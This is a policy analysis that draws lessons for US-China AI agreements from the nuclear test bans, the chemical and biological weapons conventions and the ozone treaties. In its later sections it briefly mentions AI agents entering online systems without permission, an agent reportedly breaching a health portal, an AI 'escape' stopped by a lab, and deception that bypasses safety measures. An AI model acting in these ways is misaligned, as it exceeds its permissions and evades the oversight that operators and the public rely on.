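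A numerical limit made those arguments harder to settle. A government could enforce the 1963 ban by detecting an explosion in the wrong place, but to enforce the limit it had to measure an explosion through hundreds of kilometres of rock and decide whether the yield was 140 kilotons or 170. In 1988 the two countries jointly tested measuring techniques on one explosion in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, then agreed on new verification rules. The Senate, by contrast, had approved the 1963 treaty within two months of its signing. This difference supports the claim that simple bans are easier to agree on than limits, though the rivals eventually accepted a numerical limit and, as far as anyone could prove, kept to it for 14 years before it was legally binding.

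The end of the Cold War, rather than the 1963 treaty, could explain the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The Soviet Union conducted its last test in October 1990 and the United States its last in September 1992, and talks on the treaty began in 1994. One direct link to the 1963 treaty is that its parties held a conference in 1991 on a proposal to turn it into a full ban, though they did not adopt the proposal.

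A stronger link runs through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had an initial term of 25 years. In 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it. They extended it indefinitely and at the same time called for a complete test ban by 1996. The U.S. Department of Energy calls the extension "critical to proceeding with a test ban treaty". The deadline in the Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore helped lead to a test ban, but the 1963 treaty helped only indirectly, if it contributed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty at all.

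Of the treaty's contributions to a full ban, negotiating experience is the hardest to trace. The three powers returned to negotiations on a full ban in October 1977 and agreed on many of its terms, but when the talks ended they still disagreed about how to check compliance. There was no clear sign that the Moscow talks had taught diplomats how to settle that problem.

Scientists have become better at monitoring underground tests. In 1960 American officials thought they could reliably identify only underground explosions above about 20 kilotons. The body that monitors the 1996 treaty can now detect explosions of about half a kiloton. Continued testing contributed some of the knowledge behind this improvement, because scientists calibrate seismic stations using past explosions whose times and places are known. But the Department of Energy marks only 22 of more than 800 American underground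 tests as especially valuable for this purpose, so calibration hardly required the several hundred others.

### Did the treaty calm the public?

Critics who call the treaty a replacement argue that it removed the fallout people were protesting about and left the weapons programmes alone. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, traced Americans' declining involvement with the issue between 1963 and 1980. According to Foreign Policy In Focus' *when the left turned its back on nuclear disarmament*, Boyer considered the comforting possibility that people relaxed because the danger had diminished, but objected that work on weapons continued.

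The decline is well documented. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* describes a dramatic fall in resistance to nuclear weapons from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s. Some activists were exhausted, and many, like much of the public, believed that the treaty and better relations with Moscow had ended the crisis. International Disarmament Institute's *Nuclear Freeze Campaign, 1970s-1980s* blames both the treaty and the Vietnam War for the loss of momentum in SANE, the main American group campaigning for a test ban.

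These causes are hard to separate, but the dates help a little. Gallup figures in the Wisconsin Historical Society's *Living Under a Mushroom Cloud* suggest that American concern about nuclear war fell from 64 per cent in 1959 to 16 per cent in 1964. The Vietnam War did not become the peace movement's main concern until 1965, so it can't explain that drop. The treaty may explain it, but so may relief after the Cuban missile crisis, and two polls five years apart can't show which mattered more.

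The treaty had no such immediate effect outside the United States. About 200,000 people joined antinuclear marches in 13 countries in the spring of 1962, and by 1964 the number had reached half a million, in 20 countries. This growth suggests that the treaty had not satisfied the marchers.

Protest faded after the treaty, but the treaty counts as a substitute only if stronger protest would have produced a full ban sooner. The 1980s give some reason to doubt this. A mass movement for a nuclear freeze arose in the United States early in that decade. Randall Forsberg, who wrote its founding statement, had wondered why the negotiators of 1963 did not split the difference between seven inspections and three, so the failure to get a full ban had helped inspire the new campaign. Yet when the Soviet Union stopped testing on its own from August 1985 to February 1987, the United States kept testing,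 with 14 tests in 1986.

Kennedy's bargain with the Joint Chiefs is better evidence than the opinion polls that the treaty substituted for a full ban, because in exchange for the partial ban he committed to the tests that a full ban would have to stop. But this effect was limited, because the bargain protected a programme that was already running at full speed. The United States held more underground tests in 1962 than in any later year.

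### Three other ways it could have gone

In 1963 the United States was already moving its tests underground, and Kennedy had promised not to be the first to resume atmospheric tests. But the Soviet Union was not moving underground, the US Joint Chiefs wanted to test in every environment, and the two countries had held 175 tests in the atmosphere or under water in 1961 and 1962. Without the treaty, at least one of them would likely have resumed open-air testing within a few years, and the other would probably have followed. The evidence supports this judgement fairly well, but it doesn't show how many tests there would have been or how much more fallout.

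A comprehensive ban in 1963 would have prevented all 1,177 later American and Soviet tests if both countries had kept to it permanently. That is an upper limit, because either country might have withdrawn or cheated. France and China would still have tested. There is better evidence about whether such a ban was possible than about what it would have done. The Senate would probably have rejected one, so the partial treaty did not displace a full ban that was ready to sign. At most, it displaced a chance of getting one later in the 1960s, and nobody can say how large that chance was.

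The third possibility is a partial treaty with a date for the next stage. The three governments could, for instance, have agreed to ban large underground tests from 1966, or to reopen talks that year. No such treaty existed, so the only evidence is from analogous cases. The 1976 start date for the 150-kiloton limit shows that a fixed date can change what governments do even when ratification stalls, but also that it encourages a rush of tests beforehand. The 1995 decision on the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a date can give other countries bargaining power.

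A fixed date for banning more tests would have conflicted with the Joint Chiefs' first condition. A date for new talks would have been much easier to accept, and might have brought the three powers back to negotiations before 1977. Of the three alternatives, this is the one the 1963 treaty could most plausibly have included, but it also has the least evidence to support it.

### Testing in 2025 and 2026

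The comprehensive treaty will enter into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of them have not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified it. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. In 1999 the treaty won 48 votes in the US Senate, short of the 67 it needed and the 80 that the partial ban had won.

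Only India, Pakistan and North Korea are confirmed to have held nuclear tests since the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. The Arms Control Association counts ten tests between them, the last in 2017. Fear that others would test in response has probably done more to restrain the major powers than the treaty, which binds none of them fully.

In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the order was puzzling because the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads. Some people thought he meant nuclear explosions and others thought he meant missiles. Losey (2025) reported in *Experts* that specialists expected that if the United States held full nuclear tests, other countries would hold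 their own and catch up in knowledge. China would have much to gain, since it has held 45 tests compared with more than 1,000 by the United States.

Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, gave a clearer account in February 2026, saying the United States would match the low-yield explosions it accuses Russia and China of holding in secret (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). His main example was a magnitude 2.75 tremor in June 2020, which he attributed to a Chinese test muffled by a large underground cavity. China called the American charges "outright lies". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found no conclusive evidence of an explosion. The head of the test-ban organisation said his monitors had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but they can't detect explosions equivalent to less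 than about 500 tonnes of TNT.

This repeats the dispute of 1959, but over smaller explosions. The alleged Chinese test was two magnitudes below the limit that the United States proposed in 1960, so the recorded ground motion was about a hundredth as large. Better instruments have shifted suspicion to explosions that would once have been too small to argue about, rather than ending it. Under a ban on every nuclear explosion, no explosion is too small to raise suspicion.

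In March another State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like (Reuters' *State Dept* (2026)). No public report of an American nuclear explosion had appeared by 1 October, when Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, described an experiment with ordinary explosives to help detect muffled tests.

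Both officials took care to exclude tests of the kind the 1963 treaty bans. Yeaw said nobody was going back to huge explosions in the atmosphere, and DiNanno said the government had not even discussed atmospheric tests. After 63 years, the partial ban is still the firmer of the two bans, partly because it is in force and easy to check, and partly because a government that wants to test can do so underground.

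### What carries over to AI

Anyone with the right aircraft or sensors could detect an atmospheric test. Few of the proposed AI lines ban anything so easy to detect. The rule on nuclear launch and Bessent's rule on major military actions concern decisions made inside command systems, where a rival can see very little. The closest equivalent to the test ban may be a ban on publicly releasing models with certain dangerous abilities. A rival would know about a release at once, although the two sides could still argue over what the model could do.

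Voters also felt the harm from fallout. Parents knew about strontium in milk, which gave Kennedy a public reason to sign the treaty and senators a reason to approve it. The AI incidents of 2026 mostly hit companies, and no voter has been harmed by a general deciding too fast with the help of software. An understanding about military AI would therefore remove no harm that the public feels, so it is unlikely to calm the public as the test ban may have done, and it lacks comparable public demand to carry a treaty through the Senate.

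Even if the 1963 treaty was a step toward ending nuclear tests, it took 11 years to reach the next limit on testing and 33 to reach the text of a full ban. Waiting was tolerable in one respect, because a test in 1990 was no more dangerous to the public than one in 1964. AI systems, however, may become much more capable within two or three years, so a first agreement on AI would help little if the second followed at the pace of the test bans.

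The 1963 treaty was acceptable to both armed forces because it still allowed underground testing. Minimal AI lines allow even more, since governments may build whatever they like as long as they avoid a few uses. The greatest difference is that moving a test underground contained nearly all of its radioactivity, while moving AI development into closed laboratories offers no such protection against loss of control, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

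## When have narrow bans grown into broader agreements?

Chemical and biological weapons are the best example of a narrow ban that grew, although the chemical weapons ban took longer to broaden than the nuclear test ban. Governments took 68 years to get from a ban on using chemical weapons to a ban on possessing them that inspectors could check. They took 33 years to get from the partial test ban to the text of a complete one.

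| Agreement | What it forbids | Inspections | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Using chemical or biological weapons in war | None | |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Making or keeping biological weapons | None | 47 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Making, keeping or using chemical weapons; parties must destroy their stocks | Permanent inspectorate | 21 years |

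### From use to possession

The Geneva Protocol let countries make and store the weapons it forbade them to use. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and others also reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so in practice they promised only not to use the weapons first. The United States signed in 1925 but did not ratify until 1975. Italy had ratified the protocol but used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s.

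The protocol did not require its parties to meet again or consider stricter rules, and they agreed on none for more than 40 years. In 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, because disputes over inspection were holding up a ban on both chemical and biological weapons. President Nixon renounced biological weapons the following year. American officials considered them slow and unpredictable in battle, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

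The Biological Weapons Convention bans its parties from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents for use as weapons. USINFO (2001), a US government information service, noted that the treaty included no means of verification or enforcement. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

The United States thus gave up a weapon it had already decided to do without, another example of the selection effect. The Soviet Union kept its weapons and, soon after signing, built up a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in laboratories that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a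 senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

The ban was simple, but one of its main sponsors violated it for about 17 years before the others learned the extent of the violations. This is a serious warning for anyone who wants bright lines without inspection.

### Why chemical weapons got inspectors

The parties to the 1972 convention had promised to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, and did so for two decades. Much of the progress came after 1985, when Congress ordered the US Army to destroy most of its ageing chemical stock. In 1987 the Soviet Union, under Gorbachev, accepted inspections on demand. Iraq killed thousands of people with gas in its war with Iran and in the Kurdish town of Halabja, which gave both superpowers a reason to worry about who else might acquire such weapons. According to ScienceAlert, Gorbachev and President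 George H. W. Bush then agreed that their two countries would stop production and destroy their stocks. The countries with the two largest stocks had therefore already made most of their concessions before other countries were asked to join the 1993 convention.

The convention took effect in 1997. A permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, inspects military sites and ordinary chemical plants. OPCW (2023) confirmed that by July 2023 it had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, 72,304 tonnes in all. Most of this had belonged to Russia, which declared roughly 40,000 tonnes, and the United States, which declared nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. The United States had ten years to destroy its stockpile but took 26.

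Other governments helped pay to destroy Russia's chemical weapons. Germany, which had none of its own, spent more than 350 million euros on this, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Milestone along the way to disarmament*.

The record of destruction under the Chemical Weapons Convention covers only declared weapons. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later blamed its air force for new chemical attacks. But the convention required far more than the Geneva Protocol had, and the countries with the largest stockpiles did most of what they promised.

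### Why biological weapons did not

In 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a protocol that would add declarations and site visits. By July 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a full draft. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that over 50 of the roughly 55 participating countries supported it as the basis for a final decision.

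On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft, saying it would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and confidential business information at risk (USINFO, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). The talks ended on 18 August without an agreed report, according to the Acronym Institute (2001). In December, about an hour before the end of a review conference, the United States proposed cancelling the negotiators' mandate (Frontline, *Verification woes*). The convention still has no inspectorate.

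Some specialists think the talks would have stalled anyway, because a few other countries were holding out for terms that would have weakened the convention. Mahley's objection also had some merit. An army needs chemical weapons by the tonne, and making them takes large plants, but a biological programme can grow its agents from a small sample with equipment that vaccine makers also use. Inspectors could therefore learn many of a drug company's secrets and still miss a weapons programme. This is a severe case of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

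The two conventions came from the same 1925 ban, and many of the same countries negotiated both. Only one convention got inspectors, probably largely because of the difference in what inspectors could find.

### The ozone agreements

The agreements to protect the ozone layer grew much faster. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research and exchange information, but did not promise to cut anything. Two months later British scientists published their discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The table gives the main obligations of developed countries; developing countries had more time to meet theirs.

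| Agreed | CFCs | Other chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | No cuts | No cuts |
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at 1986 levels, then a 50% cut from mid-1998 | Freeze on halons, used in fire extinguishers |
| London, 1990 | End by 2000 | End halons by 2000; two solvents added |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End by 1996 | End halons by 1994; HCFCs, a milder substitute for CFCs, added |
| Kigali, 2016 | Already ended | Cut HFCs, a later substitute that warms the climate, by 85% by 2036 in most of these countries |

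Two clauses made this easier. One requires regular assessments of the science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and the parties use these assessments to decide whether to tighten the rules. Megumi Seki of the UN's Ozone Secretariat described the process as step-by-step, "not a cold-turkey approach", in an interview for Mongabay's *Ever-evolving Montreal Protocol a model for environmental treaties* (2021).

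The other clause separates adjustments from amendments. An amendment, which can add a new chemical, takes effect only after enough countries have ratified it. An adjustment speeds up the timetable for a chemical already on the list and takes effect automatically, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin explains. If the parties cannot reach consensus on an adjustment, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote, which also binds the countries that voted against it.

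*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a statistical study of environmental treaties, recounts how companies that had lobbied against the protocol later developed profitable substitutes. By the early 1990s they wanted stricter limits, which would expand the market for those substitutes. The protocol also barred imports of the listed chemicals from countries outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join. The London meeting added a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs.

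### Why ozone may mislead

The Montreal Protocol, which supporters of AI red lines often mention, addressed a different problem from the one military rivals face. A country that secretly makes CFCs earns some money and does a little harm to everyone, but it doesn't gain the power to defeat its neighbours. Other countries can therefore tolerate some cheating while they try to detect it, but a government that fears a rival will secretly gain a decisive lead in AI can't.

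Cheating on CFCs is also easier to notice because the gases end up in air that everyone can sample, while no similar measurement can show whether a general reads targets before approving them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions soon fell.

The ozone agreements also began without a bright line. Governments first promised to do research, then agreed to a percentage cut, and accepted a complete ban once they knew they could tolerate it. If AI rivals followed the same path, they would agree to numerical limits early and to a simple prohibition at the end.

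### Start shallow or start deep?

Some scholars think weak agreements tend to deepen because governments that take part learn about the problem, get used to dealing with each other and come to want more cooperation. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, calls this the transformationalist view and disputes it. Its supporters think an agreement should begin with nearly every country as a member, soft obligations, near-unanimous decisions and no coercive enforcement. A minimal AI agreement between two rivals would have all of these features except broad membership.

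Tina Birmpili (2018), who ran the Ozone Secretariat, gives this view some support. She writes that the most important lesson of the Kigali talks was to create optimism, a sense of ownership and trust among all nations. But those countries had by then cooperated for 29 years under rules that clearly worked, so the trust may have been as much a result of deep cooperation as a cause of it.

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) defends the opposite strategy of starting with a few keen countries and strict rules, then admitting others as they become willing to accept them. Suppose five countries of equal size would cut their pollution by up to 10, 20, 50, 60 and 70 per cent. If all five must agree on the same cut, the group's total falls by 10 per cent. If the three keenest start alone, each can cut by 50 per cent, which lowers the group's total by 30 per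 cent. When a cheaper technology arrives, the other two can join at 50 per cent. If they had been members from the start, they could have kept everyone at 10 per cent.

Downs also doubts that talking changes governments' minds, and points instead to changes in technology and prices. The United States, the largest producer and consumer of CFCs in 1985, led the campaign against them partly because its chemical companies were quick to develop substitutes. Reconnaissance satellites made arms control agreements easier by reducing the need for inspectors. Long negotiations over Cyprus, Taiwan and Korea, by contrast, had changed little.

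But Downs concedes that his strategy often doesn't suit security, because an agreement that leaves out the reluctant countries may achieve next to nothing. His example is a ban on missile-defence research among developing countries. A strict AI agreement without the United States or China would have a similar weakness. Two rivals can't start with a smaller group, so if one is reluctant, the choice is between a shallow agreement and none. That makes the transformationalist route more attractive for AI than Downs's criticism suggests, but no more likely to work.

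### How often do agreements deepen?

Downs compared 14 environmental agreements that had all the features transformationalists recommend with seven that had started small and strict. The median strict agreement scored 53 per cent higher on his measure of how far members had changed their behaviour. Nearly a third of the 14 had apparently achieved nothing. The strict agreements' membership had also grown by an average of 308 per cent.

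Twenty-one agreements are a small sample, and Downs calls the scale crude. Governments also choose soft rules when they disagree, so soft rules may result from weak cooperation rather than cause it. The finding still counts against the idea that shallow agreements reliably deepen, but it doesn't show that they never do, since about two-thirds of the 14 achieved something.

*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* uses a much larger sample of 647 environmental treaties signed between 1945 and 2015. Its basic estimates imply that a treaty of average length and age, with no trade provisions, would have gained about 0.45 amendments by 2015, so most such treaties had probably never changed. Countries have never amended the 1973 agreement on polar bears, for instance, though they have amended the 1946 whaling convention 70 times.

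Most amendments to environmental treaties strengthen them. In a random sample of 183 amendments, about 60 per cent clearly improved environmental governance, another 30 per cent probably did, and only 2 per cent weakened protection.

Among treaties that did not regulate trade, those with a formal amendment procedure had roughly nine times as many amendments as otherwise similar treaties without one. Each additional provision restricting trade was associated with about 23 per cent more amendments. These are correlations, and countries that expect to revise a treaty are more likely to include an amendment procedure. *Checking for Updates* (Laurens, Hollway and Morin, 2023) also reports more amendments to treaties that had a collective body and an amendment procedure. Such features probably let governments adopt stricter rules they already want, rather than making them want stricter rules.

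Ambitious goals do not seem to create it either. Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025), in *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter*, examined environmental treaties that set specific, demanding goals without legal force. The goals could have changed what governments did in only two of the eight policy areas covered, ozone and European acid rain. Even there, they mostly encouraged countries that already wanted to act. The phrase "human control" is vaguer than any of these goals, so there is little reason to expect more from it.

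All these studies cover environmental agreements, where cheating seldom threatens a country's survival. Agreements between military rivals probably deepen less often, but there are too few of them for a similar count.

### What separates growth from stagnation

Five conditions might explain why some agreements grow: a clause that requires review or further talks, a standing body, easier verification, a fall in the value of whatever the agreement restricts, and a shock. The table compares these conditions across four attempts to broaden an agreement.

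| Attempt | Review clause | Standing body | Cheaper verification | Falling value | Shock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the Geneva Protocol to a ban on possessing biological weapons, 1925–72 | No | No | No | Yes, for the United States | No decisive one | Broader ban, secretly broken |
| From the biological ban to inspections, 1972–2001 | Yes | No, only temporary groups | No | Yes, for the United States; no, for the Soviet Union | Yes, the Soviet programme | Failure |
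| From a ban on using gas to an inspected ban on possessing it, 1925–93 | From 1972, a duty to negotiate | Only a negotiating forum | Partly, once Moscow accepted inspections | Yes | Yes, Iraq's gas attacks | Success |
| From halving CFCs to ending them, 1987–92 | Yes | Yes | Cheap from the start | Yes, thanks to substitutes | Yes, the ozone hole | Success |

Four cases can't prove much, but they can rule out some explanations of why bans grow. The biological convention had review conferences and a shock but still did not get inspectors, so a review clause and a shock together are not enough. Governments agreed to ban the possession of biological weapons without a review clause or a standing body, so neither is essential, although it took them a very long time. The one agreement that had both a review clause and a standing body grew within five years.

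In every case where governments broadened a ban, what they banned had been losing value to at least one major party. This argument risks being circular, like the claim that states give up only weapons of little use, because the agreement itself can be taken as proof that the value had fallen. But in each case some of the evidence came before the new agreement. Nixon renounced biological weapons before the 1972 convention, Congress ordered the destruction of old chemical weapons before the 1993 convention, and chemical companies were working on substitutes before governments agreed to phase out CFCs.

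A weapon's declining value does less to make inspections acceptable than to make a ban acceptable. By 2001 the United States had gone without biological weapons for three decades, but it rejected the proposed inspection protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention because of what inspectors might see in its laboratories and companies. Whether states will add inspections to a ban seems to depend more on how much inspectors can learn about cheating relative to the secrets they see.

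Shocks seem to help mainly when governments already have a framework for negotiating and a practical response available. News of the ozone hole broke just after the Vienna Convention had set up a framework for talks. The Soviet biological weapons programme was at least as alarming and led to years of negotiation, but nobody had an inspection method that the major powers trusted and would accept.

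### What a minimal AI agreement lacks

Neither the nuclear rule of 2024 nor the military understanding that Bessent described in 2026 has a review clause. This would be the easiest gap to fill, since Washington and Beijing could add a sentence setting a date to reconsider the rule and still keep the agreement minimal. Judging by the statistics, review clauses seem to make agreements easier to broaden but rarely cause them to broaden.

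The two governments also have no standing body, only a dialogue within the trade talks. The ozone assessment panels are probably a better model than the chemical weapons inspectorate, since they report on evidence without inspecting anyone. A joint panel on what AI systems can do would give both governments a shared account of the danger, though each would worry about what its own experts revealed.

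The existing military lines and a ban on fully automated AI research are both hard to check from outside, so in this respect they resemble the ban on biological weapons more than the ban on chemical weapons. A compute cap is closer to the chemical weapons ban, because large data centres are hard to hide.

The largest obstacle to a broader agreement is that the AI it would restrict is becoming more valuable. Both powers are adding autonomous weapons to their armed forces and treat advanced AI as a source of wealth and power. Software that could launch nuclear weapons by itself may be an exception, which makes the nuclear rule likely to last but gives neither side a reason to extend it to AI they do want. No company profits from stricter military rules the way makers of CFC substitutes profited from stricter ozone rules, although suppliers of monitoring equipment might one day.

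The attack on Hugging Face was a shock of a kind, and a proposal to share news of incidents followed two months later. But the attack was much milder than the one on Halabja, and even after Halabja governments took almost five years to finish the Chemical Weapons Convention. The ozone agreements' two-thirds voting rule would not speed up an agreement between two countries, because both would still have to consent.

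Even the ozone timetable may be too slow for AI. Governments took two years and nine months to get from the Montreal Protocol to the London amendment. Over that period, a fixed compute cap would become about 20 times looser if efficiency tripled every year, and almost 140 times looser if it rose sixfold every year. The 21 years between the biological and chemical weapons conventions were tolerable partly because nerve gas changed little in that time.

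Reviews of an AI agreement would therefore have to come every few months, whereas the ozone assessments come every few years. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, so they could hold these reviews without a new forum. But they would need a published rule to review, and the only one the two governments have so far is for nuclear weapons.

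## Could rivals agree on something other than bright lines?

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 prohibits nothing, so it is not a bright line. The claim that rivals can agree *only* on bright lines is therefore literally false, at least on paper. People who make the claim usually mean that rivals can agree on nothing more ambitious than bright lines, but some specialists think even those are too ambitious for now. The table compares five alternatives, starting with the least demanding.

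| Proposal | What each side would give up | Checking it needs | Likely legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of safety methods | Some know-how, which could also make the rival's AI more useful | None | Oral understanding |
| Incident notification | Secrecy about its own companies' failures | Reporting rules at home; neither side can see what the other keeps quiet | Executive agreement |
| Common tests, reporting deadlines and a compute threshold | Some of its companies' freedom to release models when they like | Each government checks its own companies and shares some results | Matching national rules, perhaps with an executive agreement |
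| Modest limits on capabilities | For the United States, part of its lead; for China, part of its chance to catch up | Evidence that the rival is not secretly going further | Executive agreement or treaty |
| Ban on developing superintelligence | Progress in general-purpose AI, perhaps for decades | Inspectors in data centres, chip tracking, intelligence | Treaty |

Most of the proposals do not specify a legal form, so the last column gives the form that would probably fit. An oral understanding can leave two governments with different versions of what they agreed, as in Shenzhen. A US president can conclude an executive agreement without a Senate vote, but a successor can usually drop it just as easily. A treaty is harder to abandon but needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block it. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he would be "very wary"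 even of a channel for discussing AI with China, because he thought it would probably lead to theft of intellectual property.

### Exchange without commitments

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that technical experts from both governments meet regularly to share their methods for testing AI models and making them safer. The talks would cover a few risks, such as models that help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and would exclude chip controls, China's access to American models and China's policy of releasing models that anyone can download. Neither government would have to do anything in return for what it learned.

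MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that red lines might enter the talks "eventually", after the two sides had rebuilt a minimum of trust. Four months later, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed on one. MacCarthy and Schonander had allowed for something similar, so the announcement doesn't clearly refute them. They suggested that the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons might be a model for future understandings, because each government had chosen the policy for its own reasons. Their dispute with people who favour bright lines is therefore partly about what counts as an agreement. Two governments that announce the same policy have agreed in one sense, even if neither has changed what the other will do.

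Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls his version of this approach "AI safety in parallel". In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he argues that each country should make its AI safer for its own security, whatever the other does, and that talks would help both do this better. He thinks binding agreements with real enforcement are probably impossible for now, and would treat one as a bonus.

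A country might help its rival in this way because unsafe models can do harm abroad. MacCarthy and Schonander's earlier Tech Policy Press commentary, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 was less reliable than American models at refusing requests to make biological weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) compares testing AI models with crash-testing cars, but points out that models change after release, as developers update them and users discover new abilities. A single exchange of methods would therefore soon be out of date.

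The main objection is that safety methods can help a rival go faster. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares them to seatbelts and brakes, which let people drive more dangerously. American officials once decided not to give Pakistan the technology for locking nuclear weapons against unauthorised use, because they feared the locks would make Pakistan feel safe enough to keep its weapons closer to readiness.

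Sheehan proposes sharing only methods that improve safety far more than capability, such as one that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. But this doesn't account for how the rival reacts. Suppose a method makes each use of AI 25 per cent less likely to cause a disaster. If the rival then uses AI a third more often, the total risk is about the same as before (0.75 × 1.33 ≈ 1). Sheehan's test is probably good enough for methods of detecting dangerous abilities, but less so for methods that make AI reliable enough to put in a weapon.

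Sheehan also hopes that talks will stop each side from assuming that the other is racing recklessly. The talks would not require trust, because an official who claims to take a risk seriously has to show in detailed discussion that his side has thought about it. In the race example, a government that put the chance of disaster at 15 per cent would hold back only if it was more than 57 per cent confident that its rival would too. Evidence of serious testing that emerged in talks could raise that confidence, but evidence of careless testing would lower it.

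R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels and voluntary norms but warns negotiators to avoid binding commitments "at all costs", because China might not honor them. MacCarthy and Schonander mostly argue that more ambitious agreements are out of reach for now, whereas R Street would oppose them even if they were achievable.

### Telling each other about incidents

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that an incident channel would first require each government to make its main AI companies report serious incidents at home. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about, and probably assign technical staff to the work.

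Specialists already disagree about the threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An American agent that copied a Chinese company's files and left would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. Australia says an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health portals. That incident would not meet Triolo's test because it happened in a third country.

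A government that reports an incident reveals a weakness in its companies' systems, and perhaps what they were working on. Its rival may discover some unreported incidents when they harm it, but is unlikely to learn of an escape that a laboratory stopped in time. Triolo thinks the channel could be useful even when relations are tense, but that whether it survives depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

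A crisis line also works only if both sides answer it. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recalls that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, and China's armed forces did not connect the call. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum that draws on the two countries' regular military talks about encounters at sea. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. Regular meetings would not guarantee that China answered in a crisis, but officials who met several times a year would at least know whom to call.

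The lack of suitable institutions may be a bigger problem than the lack of suitable wording. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has yet brought together people who can test models, people who handle national security, and direct access to the top leaders. A bright line can do without such an institution, but only if nobody plans to check compliance. In that respect, a simple ban is easier than an exchange of information.

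### Common tests and reporting deadlines

The Strategic Foresight Group combines its compute band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP with tests before release and a deadline of about 72 hours for reporting serious incidents. GCSP lists the four risks its plan covers: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot reliably control. Reportable incidents would include theft of model weights and deception that bypasses safety measures.

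The group bases its case on how similar national rules have become. New York's law on advanced AI sets a reporting window of about 72 hours. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework requires tests for extreme risks before release. In June 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

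Similar domestic rules are useful, but either government can change its own without breaking a promise to the other, and Trump's order explicitly rejects compulsory licensing. The two governments can also use the same term for different aims. GCSP lists mass manipulation among the risks that "nobody disputes", but Sheehan explains that China's early AI regulations were meant to protect its existing controls on information. Many Americans would say those controls violate free speech. The two countries would probably find it easier to agree on tests for whether AI can help with biological weapons.

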